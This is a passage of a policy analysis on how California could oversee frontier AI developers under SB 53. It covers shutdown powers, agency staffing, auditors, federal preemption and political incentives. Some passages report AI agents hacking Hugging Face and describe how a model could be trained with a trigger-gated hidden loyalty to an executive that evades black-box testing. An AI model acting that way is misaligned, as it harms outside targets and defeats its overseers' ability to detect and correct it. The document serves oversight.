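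A criminal case can separate an executive from a model much faster, though it is no help if her conduct is alarming but legal. If officers have probable cause to believe that she directed a model to break into a rival's network, they can arrest her, and a judge can make her release conditional on staying away from the company's systems. District attorneys bring most prosecutions in California, but the Attorney General can step in where a law is not being adequately enforced. A charge does not remove her from her job, though her board would find it hard to keep her.

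### The November 2026 recommendations

State officials have proposed closing part of this gap. In a September order, Newsom asked how California could require a "kill switch" for AI models (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, released its answer on November 18 after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts.

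The agency recommends that developers of large AI systems be required to show that they can shut their models down. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that state officials could then order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The requirement is sensible because an order is useless if nobody knows how to carry it out. Companies can evidently stop work when they want to. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI paused some training and testing in the summer of 2026 as its model Astra approached a critical level of hacking ability, then restarted its largest training run on August 28.

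The state would also set baseline safety standards, so an insider could report a breach without having to find a firm commitment in her employer's framework. Independent auditors would check compliance at every stage from training to deployment.

Another recommendation would let the state limit recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who praised the report, said it included a ban on the practice, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The governor's summary describes a power to limit the practice, which would be a ban only if officials set the limit at zero.

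A cap would be hard to define because engineers who write code with AI already use one model to help build the next. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would at least give officials something to measure.

Two smaller changes would help insiders directly. One would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The other would require companies to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, because a shutdown power is of little use if officials learn of an emergency two weeks late.

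The governor's announcement gives the shutdown power to "the state" without naming an office, so legislators would have to choose one. Cal OES already receives incident reports and works around the clock during disasters, but it has no experience regulating companies. The Attorney General can enforce an order in court, but would then both issue the order and defend it. The California Legislative Analyst's Office has reviewed a proposed ballot measure that would instead create a state commission. The commission could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delay expansions of a company's AI capabilities.

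None of these powers will exist until the Legislature passes a bill. Legislators can't introduce a bill based on the report until December 7, 2026, and without a special vote they must then wait 30 days before acting on it. By then Becerra will be governor, and he has promised to work with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law". An ordinary bill signed in the fall of 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency bill takes effect at once, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house and can't create a new office, which would rule out a commission.

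Some supporters don't want to wait. Newsroom America reported that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing authority. He had floated a special session in September.

*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI article for corporate risk managers, criticizes the vagueness of the word "emergency". It warns that without defined criteria, officials will have to decide under pressure on whatever evidence they have. That is a good argument for listing triggers in the law, such as a model attacking outside computers after its developer has failed to stop it. But a closed list could omit an unexpected kind of incident. In the state's view, SB 53's list did not cover the Hugging Face hack.

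A company could also object to being shut down before a court has reviewed the evidence. A mistaken shutdown may cut off a service that hospitals or banks depend on and lose the company millions of dollars an hour. However, the US Constitution does not always require a hearing first. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, because the owner could get a prompt review afterward. California could follow this example by making a shutdown order expire after a few days unless a judge extends it. Federal officials may separately object to the state regulating AI at all.

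A governor could use a shutdown power to gain more power, for example by threatening a company that had supported a rival. Quick court review and a public record of every order would reduce this danger.

Whether California could halt a model after an insider reports her own company's leaders would depend largely on how legislators define an emergency. If they borrow SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, it may not cover a chief executive who is directing a model herself. The announced recommendations also include no power to remove the chief executive, who could still be in charge when the halt order expired and the company turned the model back on.

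## Staff, money and technical expertise

For the fiscal year that began on July 1, 2026, Governor Newsom proposed eight new positions for the Attorney General and two for Cal OES to carry out SB 53. The two agencies have about 8,000 positions between them. Neither appears to have published how many of its staff could read a frontier model's training records and tell whether an insider was right about them, but the budget documents suggest that very few could.

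The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the SB 53 positions alongside the agencies' other requests, some of which are in the table.

| Agency and purpose | Positions | First-year funding |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General: SB 53 | 8 | $2.2 million |
| Attorney General: disclosure of AI-made images, video and audio (AB 853) | 4 | $1.2 million |
| Cal OES: SB 53 | 2 | $618,000 |
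| Cal OES: a guide to cooperation on AI and cybersecurity (AB 979) | 2 | $717,000 |
| Cal OES: planning for household pets in evacuations (AB 478) | 3 | $668,000 |

Newsom therefore proposed more staff and money for helping cities and counties evacuate pets than for Cal OES's work under SB 53. The Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* lists all five requests as approved, though the final budget may differ.

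### The Attorney General's office

The eight people in the SB 53 positions are to review whistleblower complaints, write the annual report on them and enforce the act, according to the Assembly Budget Committee (2026). When legislators were considering the bill, the department said it would need attorneys, analysts, information technology specialists and legal secretaries in its Consumer Protection Section, and could not do the work without new money, according to the Senate's September 2025 floor analysis. The IT specialists are the only clearly technical staff on that list. In a law office they often manage databases and evidence, which does not qualify them to judge a claim about a neural network.

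The department told the Assembly Budget Committee that it would need outside consultants "with deep technical expertise" for investigations under SB 53, and expected them to cost $250,000. It also said it lacked the legal and technical resources to enforce AB 853. Enforcing that law involves checking whether companies label AI-made images, which is much easier than finding out what somebody secretly trained a model to do.

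The money also came late. Newsom requested these positions for the fiscal year that began six months after SB 53 took effect. If the department had filled all eight positions on the first day of that year, the new staff would have been at work for eight days when OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face.

In another request, the department expects two lawyers and a secretary to litigate one or two illegal online gambling cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, the eight SB 53 staff could handle roughly three to five cases at a time, but a case against a frontier developer would probably be harder, and they also have to read the whistleblower complaints.

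The state's lawsuit against OpenAI already needs more lawyers than the SB 53 positions could supply. Besides Attorney General Bonta, the complaint names eight state lawyers: a senior assistant attorney general, two supervising deputies and five deputies. The eight SB 53 positions include analysts and secretaries, so the office must be using lawyers it pays for in other ways. Engineers or consultants may also have helped, but complaints don't list technical staff.

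In February 2026 Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). Reuters gave no headcount or budget for the program and did not mention engineers, and the office does not appear to have published these details since. The program may consist largely of the positions that Newsom had already proposed for SB 53 and other new technology laws.

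No statute appears to require the program, so a future Attorney General could drop it. SB 69 would have required something similar by making the department set up a dedicated team, hire or train technical staff and work with academics. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025) shows that two Assembly committees had passed the bill with no votes against it. The Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills will cost, then held it, and it had been stuck in committee since August 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 69*.

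More money may be hard to find. The Attorney General can pay for consumer protection cases from the Unfair Competition Law Fund, which holds penalties from earlier cases. But the state has borrowed $280 million from this fund over two years to support its general budget. According to the Senate committee's agenda, the balance is projected to fall from $216 million in mid-2025 to $1.9 million in the 2026-27 fiscal year, when the OpenAI case will need experts. The state plans to repay the loans around 2027-28 but has no binding deadline.

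### Cal OES

Legislators approved SB 53 without an estimate of what it would cost Cal OES because, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee, the amendments that gave the office its role came too late for the usual analysis. The request that followed describes the two positions as establishing the channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries, and does not mention investigating what companies send.

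Those two people can get help from the rest of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which ordinarily deals with cyberattacks. Its staff should be able to understand a report that AI agents broke into a network, because the traces resemble those of a human attack. They are less likely to have experience with a report that a chief executive has altered a model's loyalties.

On August 10, 2026, the day Cal OES told legislators that the Hugging Face hack was not reportable, Newsom announced an AI Cyber Defense Program at the center. Staff will use AI to find weaknesses in computer networks, strengthen the networks and respond to attacks, according to *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026). The announcement gives no staffing or funding figures. The program could bring in people who understand AI agents, but its purpose is to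 protect the state's infrastructure, not to check what developers do with their own models.

The center may also have less time for SB 53 because it will probably have to take on some cybersecurity work as federal help shrinks. The governor's office notes that the Trump administration has proposed cutting the federal cybersecurity agency by about 30%, and that federal funding for a service that monitored threats for state and local governments ended in late 2025.

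Cal OES has hired at least one person who has studied frontier AI policy closely. While at the University of Oxford, Michael Chen helped write the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53, and the author list that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published names Cal OES as his current employer. His job there is not public, and knowing policy doesn't mean he has experience training models. Still, he could probably recognize an important report that another official might overlook.

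The state competes with AI companies for such people. Of those on the same list, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's expert group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI.

### What a power-grab allegation would require

Suppose the safety evaluator tells the Attorney General that somebody has trained an unreleased model to secretly favor the chief executive. Lawyers can interview her and subpoena the company's records without knowing much about AI, but they would need technical expertise to find out whether she is right about the model.

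| Task | What it takes | Where the state could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who used or altered the model | Reading access logs and spotting gaps in them | Its own cybersecurity and cybercrime staff |
| Find the training that changed the model | Comparing training data, code and saved versions of the model | Consultants who have trained large models |
| Test whether the model favors the chief executive | Many pairs of requests, and the ability to run the model | Consultants or a nonprofit testing group |
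| Look for the loyalty inside the model | Research methods for interpreting a model's weights and internal activity | A university or specialist laboratory |

The state can already do much of the first task. The Attorney General has a cybercrime section, and hacking investigators routinely read access logs. The section could use the logs to confirm that an unexplained training job came from the chief executive's office, which might be enough to prove that the company breached its framework even if nobody tested the model.

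Testing the model is harder. An examiner might ask it to settle a dispute between two managers, then repeat the request with the chief executive in place of one of them. If the model consistently sided with the chief executive on identical facts, that would be good evidence of a hidden loyalty. But a careful saboteur would train the model to behave normally until it encountered a trigger, such as a code phrase or a login from a particular account. Examiners who didn't know the trigger could send a million requests and find nothing, so a clean result would not prove the evaluator wrong. If she could tell them the trigger, they might need only an afternoon to test her claim.

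Access to the weights and training data also matters a great deal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. The researchers did not try to build the kind of loyalty a determined executive might want, so a real case could be harder. If a company offered the state only an account for using the model, the state should regard any test it ran that way as weak.

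The expected consulting budget of $250,000 would not buy much of this work. The department expects computer science experts to charge $500 to $1,000 an hour, or more, in cases against social media companies. At those rates, the budget would pay for 250 to 500 hours, or one person for roughly six to 12 weeks. With a good lead from an insider, that could be enough to examine one training run, but not to search through everything a frontier developer trained in a year.

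A consultant whom both sides trust may also be hard to find. Many people who know how to train a frontier model work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to be paid by one. A former employee of the accused company may be bound by confidentiality agreements or own its shares, and a rival's engineer should not see the accused company's trade secrets.

AI could do some of the reading. Current models can search large collections of code and logs much faster than a small team of lawyers, and a human expert could check what the models find. However, the state would be unwise to ask OpenAI's model to judge evidence against OpenAI. Sending subpoenaed material to any outside company's servers could also breach the state's secrecy rules. An open-weight model running on the state's own computers would avoid both problems but be less capable than the best commercial models.

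The state could also seek outside help. METR investigated the Hugging Face hack, and University of California researchers study how to test and interpret models. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested frontier models, but asking it for help could alert a chief executive who has allies in Washington. Outside researchers may also lack the computers to run a frontier model. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that might eventually provide those computers, but the consortium's plan is not due until January 1, 2027.

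The insider will often be the cheapest expert available to the state. She can explain what a log entry means, which test would settle the matter and which excuse the company will probably give. Investigators still need someone independent to check her account, because she may be mistaken or have a grievance. She can make their job easier by writing a plain summary for the lawyers and attaching technical details that another engineer could test.

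### The new laws on verifiers and auditors

Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026 that are meant to create a supply of trustworthy outside experts. SB 813 sets up a system for recognizing independent verification organizations, which assess the risks of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 creates a voluntary program, which the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes as the first of its kind in the nation. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide how organizations apply to become verifiers and what qualifies them. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs the agency to consider each applicant's technical staff, methods and independence from the companies it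 assesses. A developer may pay a verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier, and it gives verifiers no right to enter a company or examine its models. So neither the Attorney General nor Cal OES can order a verifier to check an insider's claim without the company's consent. The Attorney General could hire a verifier as a consultant and give it evidence obtained by subpoena or in a lawsuit. The office can already hire any qualified firm this way, so the main benefit of SB 813 would be a list of organizations whose competence and independence another state agency had reviewed.

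The state would need to choose carefully from that list. A firm that had already assessed the accused company might have to admit that it had missed something, and one that hoped for work from other developers might be reluctant to side with an insider. SB 813 bars payments tied to results, but firms would still want to keep their customers.

The law could also help an accused company defend itself. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence. If the company showed the court a favorable audit, the state would have to explain why the audit did not settle the matter. For example, an honest auditor might have found nothing wrong because they tested the model without knowing about a secret trigger.

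AB 1405 will probably take longer to help. The version CalMatters summarizes, from about June 2026, gave the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2029, to open a registry of auditors. Auditors would pay annual fees, and anyone could report a registered auditor for misconduct. An employee could report an auditor she saw agree to leave a model out of an assessment. If her company instead hid the model from the auditor, the misconduct would be the company's, and she would do better to go to the Attorney General.

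So for most of 2027, an insider can't count on either law to provide someone to check her claim. State officials recommended compulsory audits in November, but these are not yet law.

### New York's office

New York has assigned oversight of frontier developers to a new office within its Department of Financial Services. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's law with California's, but New York's office can also write rules for developers, while SB 53 gives California's agencies almost no power to do so.

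The choice of department has advantages. The department has long sent examiners into banks and insurance companies, has enforced its own cybersecurity rules since 2017, and usually recovers its costs from the companies it supervises. California often pays for regulation this way too, as the Legislative Analyst's Office told the Assembly Budget Committee in a discussion of firearms fees. The proposed SB 53 positions, however, depend on the state's general budget. A fee on large frontier developers could pay for 20 engineers at negligible cost to each developer.

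Bank examiners are not experts in neural networks, so New York will have to compete for the same scarce specialists as California. New York's law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, and the new office has yet to handle a case. The state's attorney general will still bring the lawsuits, so an insider's evidence may have to pass between an agency that understands it and one that can act on it, as in California.

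## Federal challenges to California's reporting law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. Congress could pass a statute that preempts the act, or a company or the US Justice Department could ask a court to rule that the act conflicts with federal law, burdens interstate commerce or compels speech. Most of these challenges threaten the act's reporting requirements for companies more than its protections for employees who warn the state.

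### The executive order and the task force

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a process for discouraging, challenging and possibly preempting state AI laws, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The order directed the Justice Department to form a team to sue states and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Such a standard could directly affect SB 53.

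The US attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. The memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats Trump's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The task force cannot set aside a state law itself. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must first refer the law, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must grant an injunction. Companies have to obey the state law until a court grants that injunction.

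The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The claim is right about presidents acting alone but slightly too strong about agencies, because a valid federal regulation can displace state law, though only if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. The US Supreme Court applied that rule to the FCC in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The FCC regulates communications, so it would struggle to show that Congress had given it power over how companies train AI models.

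The Justice Department first intervened against a state AI law on April 24, 2026, when it moved to join xAI's lawsuit over a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department claimed that the law violates the Equal Protection Clause by compelling discrimination, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. That claim would not work against SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination. But xAI also argued that Colorado was compelling speech, regulating companies in other states and using vague terms, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. A company could make all three arguments against SB 53.

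No suit against SB 53 itself has drawn as much attention. OpenAI would be an awkward plaintiff because it asked California to strengthen the act after the Hugging Face hack. A suit by xAI would be less surprising because it has already sued California over another AI law.

### A statute from Congress

Congress can override SB 53 by saying so in a statute. Its first prominent attempt to stop states from regulating AI failed in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* recounts.

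Later proposals paired preemption of state laws with federal rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They then spent seven weeks revising the parts on frontier models and narrowing the preemption, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

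The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new, because they took effect before the bill. But the bill would also bar states from enforcing such obligations, and the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53 as a target. A court would probably side with the companies unless Congress changed the wording.

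The federal rules would in some ways be better than the ones they replaced. SB 53 requires a company to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack under it. State attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue over violations. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53 has no daily penalty.

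The Secretary of Commerce could also order the suspension of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one used only inside the company. The order could apply to particular people, so it could stop a chief executive's office from using a model while leaving it available to everyone else. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to SB 53's and covers crimes only if the model commits them without meaningful human oversight, so it would also exclude most leadership power grabs.

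The bill would also limit California's ability to sue on its own. Under its rules on independent verification, a state attorney general cannot sue a company over a violation that the US attorney general is already suing over. If the state sues first, a later federal suit over the same violation pauses the state's case. A company whose chief executive had allies in the federal government might therefore welcome a weak federal suit that ended in a small settlement.

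For insiders, the worst feature of the July bill is that it has no whistleblower section. The June draft protected employees and independent contractors who reported violations of federal law related to AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online critique, points out that anyone could report an incident through the new federal channel, but an employee who did so could be fired for it. The bill would not prevent this, though California law would still protect many employees who used the channel.

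The text may have changed since. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19 and promised the full bill later, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both houses. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own plan for catastrophic AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. But a bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house, and Trump wants to displace state laws. The change of control makes Congress less likely to preempt SB 53 without replacing it. It may make Democrats more likely to accept preemption in return for stronger federal rules, as Trahan already has.

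### Conflict with federal law

Federal law also overrides a state law if a company can't obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The federal government could argue that SB 53 obstructs a national policy of keeping regulation light. California could reply that only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can make a policy that overrides state law, and that no federal statute yet regulates catastrophic risk from frontier models.

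A claim that SB 53 conflicts with federal law would be weak today. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug maker argued that federal approval of its warning label protected it from a state lawsuit demanding a stronger warning. The Supreme Court disagreed and gave little weight to the regulator's opinion that such lawsuits obstructed its work. Companies could cite *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag, but that decision relied on a federal regulation that deliberately gave car makers a choice of safety equipment. The claim against SB 53 would be stronger if a federal agency validly adopted a rule that gave AI developers a similar choice.

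### The Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden them excessively. Frontier AI companies train models in several states and sell them everywhere, so they could argue that California is regulating the whole country.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) greatly weakened that argument. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small enclosures, although nearly all the pigs lived in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the law, which treated farmers in California and elsewhere alike. SB 53 also treats companies alike wherever they are based. Complying with it costs them far less than rebuilding barns, because the leading developers had already chosen to publish safety frameworks.

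The act's one weakness here is that its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention California, so read literally, it covers a company with no staff, customers or computers in the state. A court would probably avoid the problem by not applying the act to such a company. It might also refuse to protect an employee who lives and works in Texas, because California courts generally presume that the state's laws don't govern conduct elsewhere.

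### The First Amendment

The most serious constitutional threat to SB 53 is the claim that it forces companies to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are more skeptical when a state makes a company give an opinion on a disputed subject. SB 53 requires companies to disclose facts, such as the date of an incident, but also assessments that are partly matters of judgment, such as the likelihood that a model will help somebody build a biological weapon.

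A dispute over two California climate laws shows why this could matter. SB 253 requires companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report their climate-related financial risks. In November 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, paused SB 261 during an appeal but let SB 253 proceed. The pause spared thousands of companies a January 1 deadline, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025).

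The law firm FBT Gibbons infers in *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting* that the judges found written accounts of risk more troubling than measurements. The trial court had also applied a stricter test to SB 261, as the firm notes in *Ninth Circuit's January 9, 2026 Hearing on SB 261*. But the firm suggests another explanation: SB 261's deadline came first, and a company can't take back a published statement. The order didn't decide whether either law was constitutional. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) reports that the two sides argued at the January 2026 hearing over whether the laws require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

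An earlier Ninth Circuit decision involved reports even more like SB 53's internal-use summaries. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content. The court held that the First Amendment applied even though the reports were confidential, because the state was still forcing companies to form opinions and write them down.

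California can distinguish SB 53 from that law. SB 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not whether lawful speech is harmful. It also lets each company choose how to assess its risks, and the internal-use rule requires only a summary of assessments the company has made. This discretion makes the summaries a weak check on companies, but it helps California defend the law in court.

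The first AI case on these questions is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a general description of their training data. xAI says the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026).

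xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a group that supports the law, said in July that it expected a decision later in the year. Lawfare argues that the decision may shape how courts treat other AI transparency laws. A win for California would help SB 53 but not settle its fate, because describing a data set is more factual than judging a catastrophic risk. SB 53 is in a better position on trade secrets, since companies can redact them from the documents they publish.

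### Where SB 53 already yields

Legislators expected some of these challenges and included a clause, reproduced in AGORA, that keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one part. For example, employees could still report to the Attorney General even if a court struck down the requirement for internal-use summaries as compelled opinion.

The act also does not apply "to the extent" that federal law preempts it. That would be true without the clause, but the wording encourages courts to set aside only the parts that conflict with federal law.

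SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. This exception limits the state more than one for federal law would, because the company that SB 53 regulates helps write the contract. An executive who wanted to keep a project from the state could ask a friendly agency for a strict secrecy clause.

The word "strictly" probably limits the clause to cases where the developer cannot obey both the contract and SB 53, so a general promise of confidentiality would not be enough. The developer could often report an incident without revealing what the agency was using the model for. The clause also covers only contracts with a federal entity. If the developer supplies its model to a defense contractor, which then sells a finished system to the Pentagon, the agreement between the developer and the contractor cannot override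 SB 53.

Cal OES can also reduce the risk of a conflict with federal law by accepting compliance with an equivalent federal incident rule. It must do so by regulation, and must revoke the regulation if the federal rule no longer qualifies. Breaking the federal standard would still violate SB 53, so a company might object that only federal officials can punish it for misleading a federal agency. It could cite *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), in which the Supreme Court blocked state claims over fraud on a federal regulator.

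### What an insider would lose

The table estimates which rules would survive if Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act or if a company brought a constitutional challenge. A claim that the rules conflict with existing federal law would probably not displace any of them.

| California rule | FRONTIER Act | Commerce Clause | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries | Probably lost | Probably survive | At risk where they require judgments about danger |
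| Incident reports | Probably lost | Probably survive | Probably survive |
| SB 53's whistleblower sections | Mostly survive | Probably survive | Very likely survive |
| General whistleblower law | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Unfair Competition Law | Survives, with limits on court orders | Survives | Survives for misleading commercial claims |

SB 53's whistleblower sections would probably survive federal challenges because they regulate how a company treats its staff. The FRONTIER Act preempts rules on what "a developer" discloses, and an employee who calls the Attorney General is not the developer. The sections also do not force companies to express opinions, except in the monthly updates they must give through the internal channel on how they are handling a concern. A company might argue that these updates are disclosures about risk management and therefore preempted, but the ban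 on retaliation would remain.

If federal law displaced SB 53's rules for companies, a covered employee could still report a catastrophic danger, but there would be few violations of SB 53 left to report.

The general whistleblower law would fill much of the gap because it covers violations of both federal and state law. The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to follow their frameworks, so the evaluator who found the unreviewed third model could report a federal violation to California's Attorney General and still be protected.

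The state might find it harder to check the insider's report. It would lose the summaries that companies send to Cal OES, and the Attorney General would receive any federal replacement only if the office opted in and federal officials passed it on. The state could still issue subpoenas, because that power comes from older law, but a developer could delay them by arguing preemption, as the oil and gas companies did in *Younger v. Jensen*.

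The Unfair Competition Law would still apply because the FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. The state could not use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce the parts of SB 53 that Congress had displaced, but it could still sue over deception. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on this law and on public nuisance, so most of the case could continue. OpenAI would have a better argument against a court order requiring outside audits, since audits are among the areas the bill reserves for federal rules. The state could more easily defend an order to test models on more secure computers.

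### When the misuse serves a federal agency

Suppose a chief executive lets a federal intelligence agency use an unreleased model to compile files on the president's critics, in return for favorable treatment of her company. The exclusion for lawful federal activity would not cover an illegal program, but reporting to California would still be much less useful to an employee than in an ordinary case.

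California can generally apply neutral laws to federal contractors, but it can't use them to control what the federal government does. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not apply its ban on private detention centers to companies that held immigrants for the federal government. Requiring a developer to publish a framework interferes much less with a federal agency than that ban did. A court order forbidding the developer to run the agency's model would be far harder to defend than the publication requirement.

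The nearest precedent for an investigation is New Jersey's. In 2006, its attorney general subpoenaed telephone companies about reports that they had secretly given customers' records to the National Security Agency, and the federal government sued to stop the state. In 2007, a federal judge in San Francisco refused to rule that such state investigations were completely barred. In 2008, Congress barred states from investigating communications companies' alleged help to intelligence agencies, and the judge applied that law the next year. A frontier developer that stores customers' messages might argue that the law protects it too.

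The federal government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which could end California's case even if the employee is right. If her evidence is classified, giving it to a state official without authorization may be a federal crime, and no California whistleblower law can excuse that.

She would do better to consult a lawyer who has handled such cases, then take classified evidence to an official cleared to see it, such as the agency's inspector general. SB 53 protects a covered employee's disclosures to a federal authority, so she could still have a claim under California law if her company punished her for the disclosure. She could also tell the Attorney General about misconduct that involves no secrets, such as a false public statement about the company's safety reviews. The state might be able to pursue that violation even if it could never investigate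 the agency.

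## The political incentives of the officials who receive reports

Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's fines, so what happens to an employee's report depends partly on what the Attorney General stands to gain or lose by suing a frontier developer. Until January 2031 the Attorney General will probably be Rob Bonta, a Democrat who won re-election on November 3, 2026. Cal OES answers to the governor, and a new governor is about to take office.

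### Bonta's re-election

Rob Bonta won another term as attorney general, leading his Republican opponent, Michael Gates, by 63.6% of the vote to 36.4% in an early count, according to the Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026). Gates was an Orange County city administrator who had briefly worked in the Justice Department under the current Trump administration, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Wins 2nd Term Over Michael Gates*. Bonta promised to counter Trump's effect on California and Gates promised more money for local law enforcement, so the result is weak evidence of what voters want done about AI companies.

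California limits an Attorney General to two terms. Newsom appointed Bonta in 2021 to finish Xavier Becerra's term. That partial term doesn't count toward the limit because less than half of it remained, but the terms Bonta won in 2022 and 2026 do. Bonta can't run for the office again, so an AI company can't threaten to fund a challenger, and voters can't remove him at the next election for ignoring a report.

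Bonta may still want another office. His three immediate predecessors all went on to higher office: Jerry Brown became governor, Kamala Harris a US senator and then vice president, and Becerra federal health secretary and now governor-elect. Bonta considered running for governor in 2026 before deciding to seek re-election. He does not appear to have announced what he will do next. Becerra can seek a second term in 2030, so Bonta may have to wait to run for governor or seek a different office.

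### Reasons to sue

Suing a large AI company is probably good politics in California right now. Most of the candidates the technology industry backed in the state's June primaries lost, which KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results* took as a sign of growing hostility to the industry. Cheng reported that in September, after AI companies issued safety warnings, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the matter "a top priority for our office" and "all hands on deck". A union endorsement on his campaign page *Donate to re-elect Rob Bonta California Attorney General* also praises him for holding "big corporations" accountable.

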